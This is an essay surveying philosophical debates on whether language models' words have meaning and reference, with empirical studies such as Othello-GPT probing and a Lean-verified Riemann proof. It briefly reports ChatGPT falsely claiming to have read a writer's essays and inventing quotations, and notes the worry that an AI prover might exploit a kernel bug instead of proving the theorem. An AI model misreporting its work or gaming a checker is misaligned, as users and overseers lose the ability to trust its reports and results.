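Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because people constantly have new things to say, so without meaning it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner can also find rules. For example, a system that has worked out how addition behaves can answer sums it has never seen. As models handle more new cases, defenders of the thesis have to rely either on a test that nobody has found yet or on Searle's view that a system could pass every test without understanding.

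### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition that the argument starts from. They point out that words like "justice" have meaning without an object to point to, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. On their view, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies largely in what philosophers call its conceptual role, which is its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery, rather than in a list of known stamps. We would still recognise a stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, by what it is for, because people would pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

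Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such relations from text because human concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complicated system from a record of one changing quantity. This result shows that we can't assume expressions reveal nothing about what produced them, though it doesn't prove that text is such a record. Whether a particular model has learned the right relations depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and we can't determine that from its training data and objective.

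They don't claim that the octopus knows everything about coconuts. It doesn't know what they look like, for instance, much as people once didn't know the chemical composition of water. They treat reference as one part of a word's conceptual role, which matters for only some words.

There is disagreement about how much a model must learn to have a concept. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally require sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. Representing "stamp" and "letter" as closely related would therefore not be enough; a model should also be able to infer that a letter without a stamp may not arrive.

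Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a pattern of relations never determines what it is a pattern of. The rules for "and" in logic have the same structure as an electrical circuit that is on only when both of its inputs are on. Following these rules therefore expresses the idea of "and" only if the sentences being joined already mean something. The objection seems strong for a single logical word but is weaker for a whole vocabulary, since it is hard to think of anything besides the world people write about that would fit all the relations among English words. Still, structure alone may never rule out every alternative.

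Specialists have not settled the question. In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs mean nothing, because the models cannot plausibly have these intentions. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model has had contact with the things its words refer to, such as coconuts.

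In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" must have meant the animal, and they think her intention gave it that meaning. They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could mean countless things in different possible languages, and a speaker has to settle on one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say the word.

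They find nothing similar in a language model. Its software cuts text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning and gives "bat" the same numerical code in both senses. Training then adjusts the model to predict tokens, and they say this is what the model intends, if it intends anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn a great deal from chatbots, but they think all chatbot text has only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by reading the text as if someone had written it. An ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like an English sentence would have the same kind of meaning. A photocopied book has real meaning because the copier preserves what the author wrote, but a language model produces new sentences.

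Stone and Stojnić (2026) give the best answer in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that even human words don't need the speaker's intention to have their ordinary meaning. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. The resulting sentence is false and would lose the speaker a point in a quiz, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a message intended for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse is mistaken about what the doctor meant, but is right that the sentence meant something.

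According to Stone and Stojnić, meaning depends on which word the speaker's mental machinery selected and on that word's history of use among other speakers. This also explains the example of Sita, who selected the word for the animal, as she intended. In a slip of the tongue, the speaker selects a word they didn't intend, and the sentence's meaning depends on the word they selected.

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also select words, which they have learned from how people use them. An ambiguous word starts with the same numerical code in every context, but the network then combines that code with the surrounding text. During training, uses of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" come to have different internal representations from uses near "din" and "banging". An ant's trail isn't produced this way. They add that we can count a chess program's outputs as chess moves even though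 the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

Their answer is less secure for words like "she", whose reference changes with the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." They argue that if a model produced this, there would be no fact about who was wearing the glasses. Stone and Stojnić reply that conventions about how sentences fit together determine what a pronoun refers to, but they acknowledge that, on the dominant view, the speaker's intentions determine this.

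Stone and Stojnić deliberately set a low bar for meaning. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Guinzburg could recognize its claims as false only because its sentences had their ordinary meaning, which they would have had whether or not ChatGPT understood them.

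## Whether a text-trained model's words refer to things

Suppose a language model was trained on millions of sentences about Paris and has never received any input besides text. Asked about France, it produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France." According to Stone and Stojnić, this sentence has its ordinary meaning, in which "Paris" refers to an actual city. But it is not obvious how the model's word could refer to a city with which the model has had no contact.

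### The vector grounding problem

Harnad asked how the symbols in a program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers that it computes from each token and the surrounding text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first posted in April 2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether any of these vectors are about dogs, uranium or rainstorms, or only register patterns in language.

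They found that researchers used "grounding" for at least five different connections:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as both the word "Paris" and a street map of Paris are about the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of seeing, hearing or moving, as when "Paris" brings back the climb up the steps of Montmartre.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "Paris" to "France", "capital" and "Seine".
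- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when one asks "Do you mean Paris in Texas?" and they settle which city they are discussing.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored information, as when a travel program looks up "Paris" in a database of airports.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Linking "Paris" to a remembered image of Montmartre does not explain what makes the image an image of Montmartre, and a database entry's connection to the city would also need explaining. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other expressions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

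The argument is a little unfair to Harnad, whose proposal they classify as sensorimotor. His iconic representations come from objects through the senses, so they are connected to the world. But he didn't explain why a pattern on the retina should count as being *about* the horse that caused it, rather than about the light or about nothing at all.

### Information and selection

To explain this, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories philosophers developed for animal brains. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Some cells in the visual cortex likewise carry information about edges, because edges in view activate them. But every effect carries information about its cause, and most effects don't represent anything. A representation can also be wrong, as when these visual cells respond to the outline of an illusory triangle.

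The theories explain error by assigning functions to representations. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops has failed. Similarly, the function of the cells in the visual cortex is to detect edges because evolution preserved them for doing so. If they respond when no edge is there, they misrepresent what is in view.

Applied to the model, the argument runs as follows:

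1. Some state inside the model carries information about Paris. The information passes from the city to people who have lived there, visited it or read about it, then into their writing, and from there into the training data.
2. Training preserved this state because the information it carries helped the model give accurate answers.
3. The state therefore represents Paris.
4. The state helps to cause the word "Paris" in the model's answer, so that word refers to Paris.

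The chain in the first step is long, but people depend on such chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts that refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model trained on text differs substantially from people because it depends on such chains for everything.

The second step is harder to defend because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is success at matching text. Post-training can apply a different standard. In the paper's simplified example, judges choose the more truthful answer from each pair, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. If the judges prefer "Paris is the capital of France" to "Lyon is the capital of France", success depends on a fact about France, and training preserves the internal states that help the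 model get this fact right.

The example assumes that judges reward only truth. Real judges reward what they believe is true, and they may also favor answers that sound helpful. This hardly matters for capital cities, which the judges know. For obscure subjects, training might preserve states that track what judges find convincing, and under the theory those states would have the wrong function. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that are easy to check.

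Another philosopher, Jumbly Grindrod, finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether a model has meaning, since base models are already impressive without that training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, because many simple organisms have internal states that mean something, and a system could produce impressive output without any such states.

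They also accept a stranger consequence. By an extraordinary coincidence, a computer could fill an untrained model with random parameters that exactly match a trained model's. On this account, the trained model's "Paris" refers to the city but the accidental copy's does not, because nothing selected the copy's states for anything. Since the two models produce the same answers with the same probabilities, no conversation could reveal which one is referring. If the account is right, reference depends on a system's history, and fluent prose is evidence of reference only to the extent that it is evidence of that history.

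### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 version relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also suggested, more speculatively, that a prompt demanding truthful answers might supply the right standard, and that pretraining might do so in narrow domains such as games. The 2026 version extends the main argument to newer ways of training on human preferences. It also develops the suggestion about pretraining into a second, still tentative argument. If the easiest way to predict some kinds of text is to keep track of what the text describes, then training on prediction alone may select for states that do this.

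The two versions also differ slightly on models that learn to match pictures with captions. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that these models fail to achieve referential grounding, because matching doesn't require them to get anything right about the world beyond the pictures. In the final version, they say it is doubtful that the models achieve it. In both versions, they deny that a camera or a body is enough for grounding by itself. In a blog post about the final version, they add that some newer robot models learn perception and action together, so training preserves states that help the robot succeed.

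One reader of that post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because they say explicitly that representing something doesn't imply understanding it. Another reader pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple control devices until the devices behave successfully. This objection is harder for them, because it suggests that a cruise control might represent a car's speed in the same sense in which a model represents Paris. They could accept this, but then representation is a very modest achievement.

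Havlík asks what use referential grounding is if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding answers one argument against understanding, that a model's words could not be about anything. It also allows the model's sentences to be true or false about the world without relying on a reader's interpretation.

### Speaking about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, approach the question without looking inside the model. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read one article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, consisting of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke repeats the claim in a text message. The claim is false because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

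Luke has plainly said something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends largely on things outside the speaker's head. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to, so someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech.

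Externalism also implies that the relations among words don't fully determine what the words refer to. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there or on Earth knows any chemistry, people in both places say the same things about "water" but are talking about different liquids. A model trained on the other planet's texts might be identical to one trained on ours, but its "water" would presumably refer to the other liquid.

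Sceptics usually argue that a model receives only form, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories, which can fix what a word refers to even if the model has no access to them. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word. They offer no decisive answer, but note that chatbots behave much more like Luke than like ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand.

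Mandelkern and Linzen consider two possible conditions for membership in a linguistic community. One is the ability to draw ordinary inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree." Models should be able to meet this condition, since they learn connections between words better than anything else. The other is an intention to use words as the community does, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention could be very slight, because young children refer to things long before they can think about reference. They leave open whether models have even a slight intention of this kind.

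Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through a screen of text. He learns to send messages, including a request to be let out and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably say he refers to Peano. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so we readily credit him with intentions. The example shows that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference, but leaves open whether a system without Izzy's wishes would also refer.

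Having words with the right history cannot be enough for membership either, or the crude program that recombined three-word sequences from *Moby Dick* would belong to the community of English speakers. How a system uses the words must also matter, but externalism doesn't specify which aspects of use count. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the case that a base model's words refer may be as strong without post-training as the case for a chatbot's, because the words have the same history, but on the selection account it is weaker.

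### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected their words to the world by perceiving things, acting on them and answering to one another for what they say. A model exploits the text these people produced. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which Floridi and his colleagues distinguish sharply from learning that Paris is the capital of France.

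Floridi and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the logician Alfred Tarski. The sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The first half of this statement mentions a sentence, and the second half makes a claim about snow. People move from one to the other whenever they check a sentence against the world. According to Floridi and colleagues, a model never makes this move and only rearranges quoted material that human readers then interpret. They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if a model's internal states track features of the world, the tracking depends on grounding that people put into the text.

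Coelho Mollo and Millière agree about the dependence, but they think it concerns how the model's states came to have meaning, not whether they have it. This seems right for any single word. Floridi and his colleagues themselves list reading other people's documents as one way to learn about Paris, and nobody thinks that someone who has only read about Paris can't refer to it.

Such a reader has, however, seen other cities, and so has somewhere to start. The disagreement is about whether a system with no direct contact with anything can borrow reference for all its words. Harnad's work on dictionaries suggests that it cannot, because a reader needs a few words that get their meaning in some other way. But that work concerned *learning* what words mean. Luke's case suggests that a speaker can refer to something while having learned very little about it, so the dictionary argument cannot settle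 the question of reference by itself.

Floridi and his colleagues also require that a speaker take responsibility for a claim and be able to defend it. No model bears responsibility in that sense, which is a good reason not to treat models' answers as testimony. But the requirement is a demanding condition on reference, since a toddler who says "dog" doesn't meet it either.

### Whether language describes the world at all

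In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that words work by pointing to reality. He imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script and discover that the left half of each tablet is enough to predict the right half. They would still want to know what the symbols mean. He thinks language models have revealed the same self-predicting structure in our own language. A model places "red" near "orange", "blood" and "firetruck" without knowing anything about redness, yet it can talk. Barenholtz concludes that human language too works by generating more language, mental imagery and eventually action.

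Language models show that a system can continue a text without contact with what the text describes, but this doesn't mean that the text describes nothing. The later lines of a tide table can be predicted from the earlier ones because the tides are regular, and the table is still about the sea. One reader of the essay made a similar point about people, who created the structure of language and who learn it as children partly by hearing which words go with which things.

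Some evidence suggests that the relations among words resemble relations among the things they describe. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews studies that compare representations learned from text with representations learned separately from images. In one study, a program tried to match words to categories of pictures without being given any correct pairs. It used only the similarities among the words and the similarities among the pictures. On a small test with ten categories, it got up to 100% of the matches right. A classifier built on the same principle sorted pictures from a standard set with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

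These results weaken the objection that a pattern of relations could fit anything equally well, and suggest that Barenholtz's "pure relations" are less detached from the world than he makes them sound. But representations can share structure without referring to anything. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, and that pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons for the words or pictures to refer to.

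### Profiles of reference

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) proposes thinking of reference as a profile, whereas much of this debate treats it as something a word either has or lacks. For a human speaker, the profile of "Paris" includes descriptions, memories, inferences and feelings, along with the ability to accept corrections and to tell the French city from Paris, Texas. No speaker uses the whole profile at once, and no two speakers have the same one. They can still talk about the same city because their profiles overlap enough and they can correct each other.

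Rhee argues that a model, though it has no memories of Paris, can acquire part of such a profile from text that records people's dealings with the city. A model has to draw on different parts of what it has learned about Paris to continue "The Louvre is located in" and "The 2015 attacks in" correctly, and it has to set most of this aside to continue a sentence about Paris, Texas. Rhee calls the result a derivative form of reference that exists as numerical structure in the model, and does not equate it with human reference or understanding.

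A system can have more or less of a profile, which fits models better than a yes or no, and parts of a profile can be tested. But the account risks confusing reference with knowledge, since Luke has almost no profile for Peano and still refers to him. Rhee means to extend externalism, though, and the two are compatible if the history of a name determines whom it refers to and the profile determines how well a speaker or model can use it.

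Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the further possibility that a model's internal states represent features of the world that match no human concept. A state we label "Paris" might instead track something that matters only for prediction. They add that for an agent that combines a language model with memory and tools, it is unclear which part of the system the content belongs to.

### Reference without evidence

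Suppose the model in the opening example has no access to the news, and it writes "The Louvre is closed today because of a strike." If its word "Paris" refers to the city, its word "Louvre" refers to the museum for the same reasons. But the model finished its training before today, so nothing in its training text bears on whether the museum is open today. Many texts support its sentence about the capital and none supports this one, but that difference is unrelated to whether the words refer to things.

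Luke's sentence could be false about Peano only because his word referred to Peano. It would still have referred to Peano if Luke had invented the story about the proof himself.

Floridi and colleagues offer a definition that helps to keep evidence and reference apart. For a question that someone asks in a situation *h*, let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that a reader finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

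*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

An answer is sound if the sources support everything the model claims in it. Any claim the sources don't support counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. One of the paper's examples is a payments company's support chatbot that gives correct programming advice, although nothing in the company's documents supports it. A sound answer can also be false if the sources are wrong.

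This defines grounding in evidence, but Floridi and his colleagues also claim that models hallucinate *because* they lack grounding in the world. They say that a model without independent access to Paris cannot tell a true sentence about the Eiffel Tower from a merely plausible one. This inference is hasty, because people whose words refer to things also make things up, and a program that copies opening hours from a museum's database will not invent a strike that closes the museum, whether or not its words refer to anything. Floridi and his colleagues themselves recommend better sources and verification so that more answers are sound, while insisting that these measures do not change a model's grounding in the world.

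Someone planning a visit to the Louvre can therefore leave the philosophy of reference aside and check the museum's website.

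## Testing for understanding: a board game, concept tests and checked proofs

Arguments about reference don't settle how well a model can use what it has learned. Researchers have studied this by looking inside models and by setting tasks where writing well doesn't help. One of the best-known experiments uses a board game to test, on a small scale, Bender and Koller's claim that a learner who sees only form cannot learn its meaning.

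### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square.

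Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each move, such as "C5" or "D6", was one token. There were 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. The researchers gave the model no description of the board, not even that C4 lies next to C5, and trained it only to predict the next move. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 140,000 championship games.

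The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen. The rate was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

A model might conceivably do this by storing a very long list of correlations between moves, without tracking the board. To find out, the researchers used probes, which are small programs that learn to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network. These probes took the 512 values that one layer of Othello-GPT computes after a move and predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. The researchers trained the probes on positions where they knew the answer and tested them on other positions.

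Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. The best probe of the model trained on random games had an error rate of 1.7%, but the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful comparison because a probe also learns, and a powerful one might work out the board from the information about the moves that even an untrained network passes on. The higher error rate on the untrained network indicates that the trained model, rather than the probe, did most of the computation needed to work out the board.

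A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the model's internal representation of the board. They took a game in progress, chose one square and gradually adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black on E6. They left the list of moves unchanged and let the model finish its calculation.

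If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the eight moves the model rated most probable after the edit, and counted each wrong move and each missing one as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 edited positions, while its original predictions, scored against the edited boards, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could not occur in any legal game, so no game in the training data could have led to it. Editing reduced the average in these cases from 2.59 errors to 0.06, which a stored list of correlations between moves would not explain.

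The model represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues thought. Their linear probes, which only add up the model's internal numbers with fixed weights, always had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a study of the same trained model, showed that the model represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and that linear probes work well when trained to identify these categories. This distinction is enough for the model because the rules are the same for both players. To identify black discs, a probe has to combine the distinction with whose turn it is, which it can't do by adding with fixed weights. The first linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong categories, and other probes that find nothing may have failed for the same reason.

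In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Local rules and false maps

The model's representation of the board may be less tidy than the word "board" suggests. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the model works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved on a particular square and the two squares beside it are occupied. Together the rules are right in nearly every position, but they may fail in rare ones. The editing experiment can't test this claim, because it changes the board after the model has worked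 it out.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues made a more general objection in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They argued that a model may almost always choose a valid next step and still have a badly distorted picture of the whole. They proposed checking whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different situations. Models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan nearly always produced legal turns but did badly on these checks. The map implied by their routes included streets that don't exist, and the models performed poorly when the researchers forced them to take detours. An Othello model trained on random games did much better on the checks than one trained on championship games.

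Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that predicting form can never reveal what produced it, though it doesn't show that prediction always does. Othello is also an unusually easy case. Its rules have no exceptions, and 20 million random games contain far more varied positions than expert play does. Text records the world much less completely than a list of moves records a game, and writers choose what to mention. The experiment also doesn't show that the model's "E6" refers to a square, since the same lists could describe any process that follows the same rules.

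### Linking words to described surroundings

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied a case closer to ordinary language. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. They gave each word one code for its use in the notes and an unrelated code for its use in speech, so at the start of training the "book" in a note was no closer to the spoken word "book" than to the spoken word "dog".

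In one test, a note mentions that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book" next, then replaced the book in the note with a toy and measured again. They did this for 100 common nouns, each in ten different contexts. For a word *w*, their measure is the average of

log [ *P*(*w* | the notes mention *w*) / *P*(*w* | the notes mention something else) ]

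This is a likelihood ratio in logarithmic form. If it is zero, the model is equally likely to say "book" in either scene, so the word is no evidence of what the notes contain. The measure rose steadily during training in two modern types of network, including the transformers that GPT models are based on. It hardly rose in LSTMs, an older type that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. Early in training, the gains were largest for words that often appeared near their counterparts in the notes. Later this pattern weakened while the gains continued, so simple co-occurrence cannot fully explain them.

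Wu and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. A handful of heads in the middle layers carried information from "book" in the notes to the point just before the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the average surprisal of the correct word (the negative logarithm of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithms are natural, a rise of that size makes a word less than half as probable. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave a surprisal of 4.76. The results were similar but somewhat weaker with photographs instead of notes.

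The title calls this symbol grounding, which seems too strong for the experiment with transcripts. A human observer had already put the scene into words, so the heads connected one symbol to another, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result can be read this way. The result is more informative about grounding in evidence, because it shows a mechanism that makes a model's next word depend on the description of the situation in its input. Wu and colleagues suggest that monitoring such heads could reveal unreliable answers before a model gives them. They have not built such a monitor, and finding the heads systematically in full-sized models is still difficult.

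### Defining a concept and applying it

Teachers often ask students to define a concept to check whether they understand it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a poor test for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme where they should have. When the researchers asked, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. It is hard to imagine a human misunderstanding of ABAB that would lead to this combination of answers.

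The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined a concept correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met given conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The material included poems from recent competitions, game theory problems by economics students, and Reddit posts in which behavioural scientists had identified psychological biases. The error rates below cover only concepts the model had defined correctly.

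| Task | Average error rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | about 28% | about 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 for classification, which is double the actual error rate. They scaled it this way so that 1 would mean guessing, since someone who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time.

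### When a human test is valid for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work, even though they cover only a tiny part of what a student might do with a concept, because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a short test will reveal the mistake.

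Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every string it treats as valid, such as a correct definition or a genuine haiku, and 0 to every other string. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a minimal set for which the following holds:

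if *f* ∈ *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. For a model, the inference is valid if the set of interpretations that models can have, *F*<sub>l</sub>, is the same as *F*<sub>h</sub>, or even just a subset of it, because then any way a model can misunderstand a concept is also a way a person can. But if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people can't, a model may pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

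This argument explains why a model's fluent definitions are weak evidence of understanding. The models defined nearly every concept correctly, including ones they often misapplied, so a correct definition was little indication that they could use the concept.

The argument is more convincing than the error rates. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks for comparison. They say people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they support this with examples. That seems right for rhymes, but less obvious for deciding whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a particular bias. The standard is also very strict, because a single wrong answer means *f* and *f*\* differ. In a further analysis, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions about it correctly. Someone who gets each question right 90% of the time,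 independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of the time.

In one of the researchers' examples, Claude wrote and answered a question about how two people at a family reunion were related. The first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. Claude answered that the two were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents. When the researchers later showed Claude this answer, it did not accept it. They count such a disagreement as misunderstanding whether the error is in the original answer or the later judgment. This is a demanding standard, since plenty of people who know what a third cousin is would also hesitate here.

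The disagreements are still informative, since a model that contradicts itself cannot be right both times. In another test, each model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But on the test that included the cousins question, o3-mini's answers and grades conflicted in about a third of cases. These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and the large differences among them suggest each new model needs its own test.

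### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians can test a proof in a way that good prose cannot influence. The Riemann hypothesis, first posed in 1859, concerns the points at which a particular function of complex numbers equals zero, and mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge did not publish a traditional paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

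An ordinary proof is an argument addressed to other mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that such proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes and rely on what readers already know. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking takes so many steps that people normally leave it to software. Before AI could do the work, writing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour.

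In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. It compares symbols, much like the man in Searle's room, and nobody supposes that it understands number theory. It accepts a step only if the rules allow it, so confident wording such as "it clearly follows that" has no effect.

A checked proof can still mislead people if it proves something other than what they think. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove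 it.

People therefore checked more than the individual steps of the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, for four reasons:

- The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people ran the whole code on their own machines without errors.
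- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no hidden assumptions.

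The extra checkers guard against errors in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that people had begun to worry that an AI system might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had seen this happen only when someone had told the system to try. He had recently written a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

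Several independent checkers would almost never all accept an invalid proof, so their acceptance is overwhelming evidence that the proof is valid. A well-written page about prime numbers is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it is almost as likely to accompany a worthless proof as a valid one.

### What the Riemann proof says about understanding

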